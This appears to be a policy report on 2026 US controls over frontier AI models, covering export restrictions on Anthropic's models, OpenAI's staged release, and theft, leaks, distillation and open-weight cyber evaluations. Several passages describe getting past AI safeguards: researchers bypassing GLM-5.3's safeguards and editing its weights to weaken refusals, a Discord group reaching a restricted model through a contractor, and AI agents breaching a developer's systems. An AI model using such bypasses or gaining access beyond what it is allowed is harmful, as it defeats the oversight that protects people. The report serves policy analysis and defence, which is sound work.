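Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible at present. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, makes the same objection and suggests that a government could reasonably ask for layers of safeguards, monitoring and user vetting that make misuse harder. The eventual settlement was closer to Reddie's suggestion. Anthropic's new classifier dealt with the reported technique but also rejected more harmless coding requests.

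Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, restored access to Mythos 5 for listed organisations by exempting them from the requirement he had already imposed. It did not rely on a new legal power. The list had more than 100 American institutions on it, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for these partners. In return, Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", a phrase that Lutnick did not explain, according to Axios. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes him as saying that the remaining requirements stayed in effect "until further notice".

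The letter did not lift the requirement on Fable 5, the version with cybersecurity filters, so the version without them returned first. That order makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than they trusted the filters. The letter also left out the foreign organisations in Anthropic's partner programme, some of which the administration had approved that spring.

In the third letter, on 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the export licence requirement for both models and again referred to an evaluation of diversion risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments he recorded: Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept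 the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, objects that the letter gives no criteria for reimposition and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic described its own commitments in more detail. It will give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publishing them and set aside computing power for government research.

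The company is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes to score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could discover it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, the finding would score very low on the first measure. If officials and the company had agreed on such a scale before June, they would at least have judged the finding by the same criteria.

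Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, but Mythos 5 did not become generally available. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5, and the Atlantic Council, a think tank, describes this limit as part of Anthropic's agreement with Lutnick. If so, Anthropic was following a restriction that export law no longer imposed. It could have supplied Mythos 5 to a British bank without a licence, but it had a strong reason to ask Washington first.

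Later versions kept the division between a public and a restricted model. In November Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 alongside Fable 5.2. It is not clear which organisations may use Mythos 5.2, or how much the government influences the choice.

### OpenAI's staged release

The government restricted the release of GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science policy office asked OpenAI to release it only to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released three versions to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

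Accounts differ on how much officials decided. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which may mean only that it sent a list. But Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time. That would let officials refuse a customer OpenAI wanted to serve.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration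 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The framework in the executive order did not exist at that point, since agencies had until 1 August to design it. OpenAI was therefore cooperating with a procedure that officials were still developing. It had no legal duty to cooperate, but Commerce had just taken a competitor's models off the market.

### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the text, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that officials were still withholding information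 about it.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the number of organisations with approved access at roughly 100. This probably refers to the more than 100 organisations that Lutnick exempted for Mythos 5 in June, though the administration had also approved 111 for Mythos Preview in the spring. OpenAI began with about 20 for GPT-5.6. No eligibility criteria are public for any of the three groups, so a hospital or small security company that wants access cannot tell what it would need to qualify.

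De Mooy accepts that governments should review such models before release and that some technical details of the tests should stay secret, but she objects to keeping the rules secret as well. For decades, export-control officials published the encryption key lengths that triggered a review while keeping their assessment methods classified, and she thinks they could do something similar for AI. She also wants written reasons, an appeal to another authority, and a time limit on the review, after which release is the default.

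Developers can design around a public threshold. De Mooy concedes this about computing power, the measure that the AI Diffusion Rule used, since better methods and later refinement can make a model more capable without crossing the threshold. A published description of the cyber tasks that trigger review would be harder to evade, though it would give attackers some idea of what officials fear. That drawback seems small because developers and independent testers already publish a good deal about what these models can do.

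### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government now decides what standard a model must meet, who receives it early and when the public may have it. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October one, so the two are not independent sources. The administration's opponents are not alone in describing the system this way. A person familiar with events used the phrase "de-facto licensing regime" to Axios the day after the first letter. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the same administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government had acted "arbitrarily and abruptly".

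The administration replies that the framework is voluntary and that the June letter addressed a particular danger. One official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. For the models' overall abilities, this is a fair answer to the charge that the government singled out Anthropic, but it does not address the finding that prompted the letter, which weaker models could reproduce. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, defended the speed of the process in Semafor, saying the department had protected both security and American leadership in two weeks.

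But officials have also said things that are hard to reconcile with a voluntary framework. The official who spoke to Axios added that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, was asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

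A licence was legally required only for Anthropic's two models, and only from 12 to 30 June. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone without breaking any law that officials had invoked. But the critics are right that, in practice, a developer with a model as capable as Mythos now has good reason to wait for approval. It must do so without the protections of an ordinary licensing system, which tells applicants what to submit and gives them a decision they can contest.

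Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other, or delaying a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, and it accepts that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos. The worry is still reasonable, because nobody outside the process could tell whether officials had chosen partners on merit.

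### Questions from Congress, and a lawsuit without a ruling

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), with twelve questions to be answered by 26 June. They asked for the factual basis for the military-intelligence risk, the technical evaluations behind it, and the names of those who had carried them out. They asked whether models still on sale had the same capability, and whether Commerce had measured every model against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to have the requirement lifted, and who would decide.

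The members asked whether Commerce had followed the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies, which requires an interagency process and public notice. Kessler gave a partial answer in July. He said that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, because BIS does not need the State, Defense and Energy departments to approve an is-informed letter as it would for a licence application.

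That may be correct for the letter as a legal instrument, but it less clearly answers the members' point. Lutnick had also relied on the emerging-technology section, and acting by letter does not obviously remove the steps that Congress attached to that power. The arrangement is odd in any case, because Commerce could cut off every foreign customer without consulting the departments that would normally have had a chance to comment if Anthropic had applied to serve one customer in Toronto.

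Kessler also denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it followed an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's role. He did not produce an assessment from before 12 June. The only public CAISI finding is the favourable one that Anthropic reported afterwards, and De Mooy says the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments.

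Legion LegalTech, an American company, filed a lawsuit on 23 June that might have settled some of this. It was building Fable 5 into software for drafting and managing legal cases, and it employed developers who worked from Canada. Legion asked a judge in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that no existing export classification covered access to a hosted model. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion blamed the government rather than Anthropic for its losses, because Anthropic had acted under threat of penalties.

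Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on whether Commerce had the authority it used. The government can therefore cite the episode as a precedent without having defended it in court, and it could avoid a ruling again by withdrawing the next requirement before a court decides whether it is lawful.

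### What would replace it

Commerce could improve matters without new legislation. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which technical features concern it, it could publish a control in a holding category of the export list, so that every developer would face the same threshold. The Atlantic Council's proposal would require Congress to act. CAISI would evaluate models, and BIS could restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to find broad, ongoing harm and send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Based on what is publicly known, the June order would have been hard to justify under that test.

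Members of Congress have put forward three larger proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much a developer would have to do before releasing a model.

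Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would be full licensing, and would put into law roughly what officials have been doing by request. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time given that Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven.

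Rozenshtein recounts that shortly before the June letter, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model when third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks, provided there were protections against political favouritism. In October, Politico published Anthropic's own confidential draft bill. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Evaluators would need no licence. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part.

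Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress, and its court test looks too demanding for the cases that matter most. Officials will often have to decide on incomplete evidence, and by the time they can prove that a catastrophe is imminent, it may be too late to prevent it. The MONITOR Act has the opposite weakness, because a slow or hostile regulator could hold back a safe model by not approving it. A fixed deadline and a quick appeal would reduce that problem. None of these schemes would by itself stop Commerce from sending another is-informed letter, so Congress would also have to decide whether Commerce could still use its export power on models that the new regulator has cleared.

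## Theft, leakage and copying through outputs

A licensing system works on recipients who ask for a model. People can also get hold of a model, or part of what it can do, without asking. There are five main ways:

- An outsider breaks into the developer's systems and copies the weights.
- An insider, such as an engineer, takes weights or know-how.
- A lawful recipient of the weights leaks them.
- People whom nobody approved use a restricted model on the provider's servers.
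- A company distils a hosted model against the provider's terms, by training its own model on the answers.

Nobody has publicly documented the theft of a frontier model's weights. There are public cases of the other kinds of unauthorised transfer, although the insider cases involve know-how rather than weights. Distillation is by far the largest in scale and the least clearly punishable under American law.

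### Outsiders and the weight file

An outsider who copied the weights would gain the whole model, free of the developer's classifiers and monitoring.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report written with the head of the security company Irregular, identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking model weights. It also sets out five security levels for defending against attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.

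The closest public event to such a theft happened in October 2026, when researchers at the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said it exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug bounty rules. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

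This suggests that a supplier's software can be an easier way in than the developer's own. It is weak evidence of how hard the weights would be to steal, since a developer can guard them far more closely than its payroll. Staff records would also be useful to someone looking for an employee to bribe or impersonate.

The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and an intelligence service that succeeded would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

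### Insiders

The best-documented insider is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account for about a year, starting in May 2022. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* lists their contents: designs for Google's AI chips and networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

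Ding took know-how for building the machines that train models, rather than a model, so there were no safeguards to lose. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to develop such systems. One of its documents, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, mentioned experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official quoted in The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) called these the first convictions for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August a federal judge threw out the espionage part of the verdict, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

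The judge, Vince Chhabria, found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Some of the prosecution's evidence about Beijing came from later, such as Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023, after the uploads had ended.

The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026)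 reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

The second insider case is only an allegation so far. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room, and on 9 October federal agents arrested one of its engineers. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses him of planning to place more devices around the office. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

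Prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations, a charge that does not require proof that he obtained a trade secret. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*. If the allegation is true, the device was meant to capture the kind of knowledge that is hardest to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways of attacking algorithmic insights, and their main remedy is to limit how many people and places hold a complete insight. This is difficult for a research company, where people do much of their work by talking to each other.

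Both men were foreign nationals with permanent residency, Ding since 2021 and the OpenAI engineer since 2020. The deemed-export rule does not apply to permanent residents, so neither employer would have needed a licence to show them controlled technology. A stricter nationality test would have applied to both men, but it would also have excluded a great many researchers who do not steal technology.

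### A leak by approved recipients

The standard example of a leak is Meta's language model LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on an internet forum, and anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not recover the ones people already had.

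People who downloaded the leaked weights gained a complete model that they could run and alter. LLaMA was strong for its time but not the most capable model available. Meta had not trained it to refuse harmful requests, so the leak removed the main safeguards, which were the vetting of applicants and the promises in the licence. Meta later published the weights of its next version itself.

No similar leak of a current frontier model is publicly known, partly because the leading American developers mostly sell hosted access to their best models and seldom give customers the weights. If they licensed weights more widely, each recipient would be another possible source of a leak. It would also be hard to tell which recipient was responsible unless each copy carried a hidden mark.

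### Unapproved users of Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as a model too dangerous for general release. A private group on the chat service Discord was using it the same day. According to the Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was.

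Members told Bloomberg that they had not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but they had used it continuously and still had access two weeks later, when the story appeared. The government's cyber defence agency, CISA, did not yet have the model, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026). Anthropic opened an investigation and found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

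The group could use the model while its access lasted and keep anything the model produced, but it did not obtain the weights. It got around the selection of users, a safeguard that matters a great deal when a model's provider relies on knowing its customers. In principle, Anthropic could still monitor the group and cut it off. But the group apparently came to light only through a news story, which suggests that monitoring was weak in the contractor's environment.

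David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had access, which probably meant thousands of people. He also thought that if a Discord group could get in, China already had. The first point is convincing. He offered no evidence for the second, but it is a reasonable guess.

In June, officials and Anthropic argued about which organisations belonged on the partner list. The Discord group was not on any list and got access through a supplier. A government that approves a company's access has not vetted that company's contractors or the developer's.

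### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about this.

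The table summarises the advisory's allegations against each company. The entry for Z.AI follows Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

| Company | Period | American models named | What the company wanted to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Reasoning, writing, agents and legal work, for R1 and V3 |
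| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5 (for Kimi K3), GPT-4o (for Kimi K2) and others | Software engineering and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering and customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and software engineering, for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agents, for Step 4 |
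| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The companies reached the models through resold accounts and intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. A White House memo in April had already described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

Anthropic had built classifiers into Fable 5 to detect copying, and the model was on sale for only three days in June before returning on 1 July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot collected a significant amount of data from it within a little over two months, despite the classifiers.

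Some of the advisory's details are puzzling. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its sources, which came out in August and September 2025. Both also came out long after the first releases of R1 and V3, though DeepSeek's updates to its models later that year may explain this. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so training on its answers was hardly an attack. The agencies may well have better evidence that they cannot publish, but the public document was not written carefully enough to settle individual accusations.

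Someone who distils a stronger model gains some of its skills without the provider's classifiers and monitoring, which matters especially for military use. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers training defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

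### China's defence, and how much distillation explains

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day as groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that is widely used, including by American companies that have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies.

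The ministry is right about the technique, and the US agencies themselves call distillation legitimate and useful. Its comparison with American companies is weaker, because many Chinese developers publish their weights under licences that allow this kind of training, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it and do not knowingly serve these customers. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that American developers face several lawsuits from writers, artists and media companies who allege that the developers trained models on their work without permission. Those lawsuits would be a better basis for arguing that there is a double standard.

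The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has achieved. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the six companies' development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries the Reuters report, adds that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

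The published quantities don't show how much these companies depend on distillation. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens of answers from American models would be far less than 1% of the total. But the later stages of training use much less data, and good examples matter more there. In one project that Reuters found, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for further training of an Alibaba model. Distillation has plausibly helped a lot with reasoning and coding, but the agencies haven't published enough evidence to support the claim that it is the core of everything these companies do.

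American officials also disagree about whether distillation could help China overtake the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). But Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, told Johnson that China could stay six to 12 months behind for 5 to 10% of the cost, then use the savings to leap ahead if the American market faltered.

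### What the law punishes

Several federal laws could apply to someone who takes a model or its capabilities. The table gives the maximum penalties for an individual on each count.

| Wrong | What it involves | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | Knowingly taking secret business information for someone else's economic benefit | 10 years and $250,000 |
| Economic espionage | Taking a trade secret while intending or knowing that it will benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years and $5 million |
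| Computer intrusion | Obtaining information from a computer without authorisation | 5 years for a first offence committed for gain |
| Export violation | Wilfully exporting an item without a required licence | 20 years and $1 million |
| Wire fraud | Using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception | Usually 20 years |
| Breach of contract | Breaking terms the user accepted | No prison; damages and loss of the account |

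An outsider who stole weights could face most of the criminal charges at once, though the export charge would depend on whether the transfer needed a licence. An insider might be allowed to open the files, which makes intrusion harder to prove, but trade-secret law still applies. Sentences can fall far below the maximum, as Ding's did.

A recipient who leaks weights breaks its contract and may also commit trade-secret theft. People who download the leaked copy never signed the contract, and the weights are hard to treat as a trade secret once they are widely available. Users like the Discord group are exposed mainly to the intrusion law, because they entered a system without permission. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise intrusion and fraud cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It does not specifically address people who steal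 AI by other means.

Distillation is harder to fit into these categories. Reuters flatly describes it as not illegal. If a customer pays under its own name and breaks the terms, the provider's main remedy is probably a contract claim. Federal trade-secret law permits reverse engineering, which distillation resembles because the distiller works from answers the provider chose to send. The Supreme Court also held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not commit computer intrusion merely by misusing access they are entitled to.

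A company that uses false identities is in a weaker legal position, because misrepresentation is an improper way to obtain a trade secret. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court accepted that using a bot to collect a large part of an insurance database could also be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The company might also face wire fraud charges. The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that tricking someone into a transaction can be fraud even if the defendant did not mean to cause a financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers are property.

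So the law treats distillation more leniently than weight theft, but the gap is narrower than "not illegal" suggests. An engineer who copies a weight file clearly risks years in prison. A company that copies some of the same capability through millions of prompts faces untested criminal theories and a contract claim. The provider would have to bring that claim against a customer that hid its identity, then enforce it in China. Some difference is fair, because the distiller gets less, pays for the answers and has to train a model itself. But a difference this large is hard to defend when the copying is deliberate and the buyer has lied about who it is.

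### Proposals to close the gap

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the main bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, in April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as querying a closed model, while bypassing the owner's access controls, to replicate it or train a competitor, as LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283* explains. The definition excludes models with published weights.

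The government would publish a list of attackers. It could also impose blocking sanctions on them or add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American exports. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that this would close a loophole that China uses to get round the chip controls.

An Entity List designation would hurt a company that needs American chips or software. By itself, it probably would not prohibit developers from answering that company's prompts, because hosted access is probably not an export. Blocking sanctions would reach further, since they forbid most dealings with the target. Either measure would work mainly as a deterrent, because developers already try to refuse these customers but fail to recognise them. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*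 that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation.

A House committee on China wants to go further and have Commerce treat model extraction as industrial espionage, with cases referred to the Justice Department. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes the plan. Ding's case suggests that espionage charges under existing law would be difficult. Prosecutors would have to prove that a distiller meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that the copying would. The September advisory claims only that the Chinese government was probably aware of what the companies were doing.

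Harrigan and a Democratic colleague, George Whitesides, proposed a milder bill in October. Their AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps the field. That definition might be the most useful part, since Chinese developers have reportedly been asking their own regulator where the boundary lies.

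Providers can act without any new law. The three agencies advise them to check identities more carefully, watch for accounts that run around the clock, and share what they find. The agencies also suggest secretly giving suspected distillers altered answers or a weaker model. This would make the stolen data less valuable, but a wrongly suspected hospital or security team would get worse answers without knowing it. Openly closing the account would alert a distiller but let an innocent customer object.

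## Published weights, which need no licence and no theft

On 16 June 2026, four days after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 without applying for a government licence or stealing the weights.

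Publishing a model's weights has features of both licensed transfer and theft. The developer consents, and the government permits the transfer, though only by not forbidding it. But no official approves a recipient or a use, and the developer doesn't know who has the weights. Anyone who downloads them has, like a thief, a private copy that the developer can't control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that this also benefits honest users, who can keep their data private and rely on a model that no provider can change or discontinue.

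### Why export rules leave publication alone

The US export regulations do not cover unclassified technology or software that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which controlled only unpublished weights, a developer would have needed a licence to send a large model's weights to a customer in China, but not to post them online, where anyone in China could download them.

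BIS deliberately left open models out. It judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. That judgement was about early 2025 and depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Under this definition, Meta's first LLaMA model was not published when Meta sent it to approved researchers, because they could not pass it on. It is less clear whether the leaked copy became published once it was freely available, since the definition concerns availability and does not plainly require the owner's consent.

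BIS could also narrow the exclusion. It already controls some published encryption software and files posted online that are ready to run on a gun-making machine. Weights resemble the gun files in that a computer can run them without anyone understanding them. But a narrower exclusion would bind mainly American developers, because a Chinese company that posts its own weights from Beijing is generally outside US export law. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but Americans can still download its models.

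The government's unpublished 2026 framework for testing new models also explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that voluntary cooperation before release was never the right tool for Moonshot's or Alibaba's models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought the exemption might unintentionally help Chinese open-source companies.

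China's draft export controls would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The second provision suggests that Beijing may want some say before a release.

### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the model's weights by 27 July. In the meantime, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI examined the model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

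The first test, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, through stages that begin with reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but did not reach the last stage on any task. The most capable closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

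The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave each model a foothold in the network and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven.

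The network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted route through it. The one success therefore shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network from the inside, but it is little evidence of how the model would do against a well-guarded one. The testers could run only some of their usual evaluations and based the model's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, so that score is less certain than other models'.

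They also tested the American models with their external safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full capabilities. This is a fair way to compare what an approved user of an unfiltered model, or a thief with its weights, could do. An ordinary customer of a closed model gets less help with an attack, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. For an attacker without approval, the practical gap was therefore smaller than the gap in scores. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights.

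### Later tests

GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced in mid-August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that this appeared to be the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai set both the length of the delay and the standard for ending it.

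Anthropic's researchers got past the added safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the researchers also edited the weights to weaken the model's refusals, and that it could still do most of its normal work. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance.

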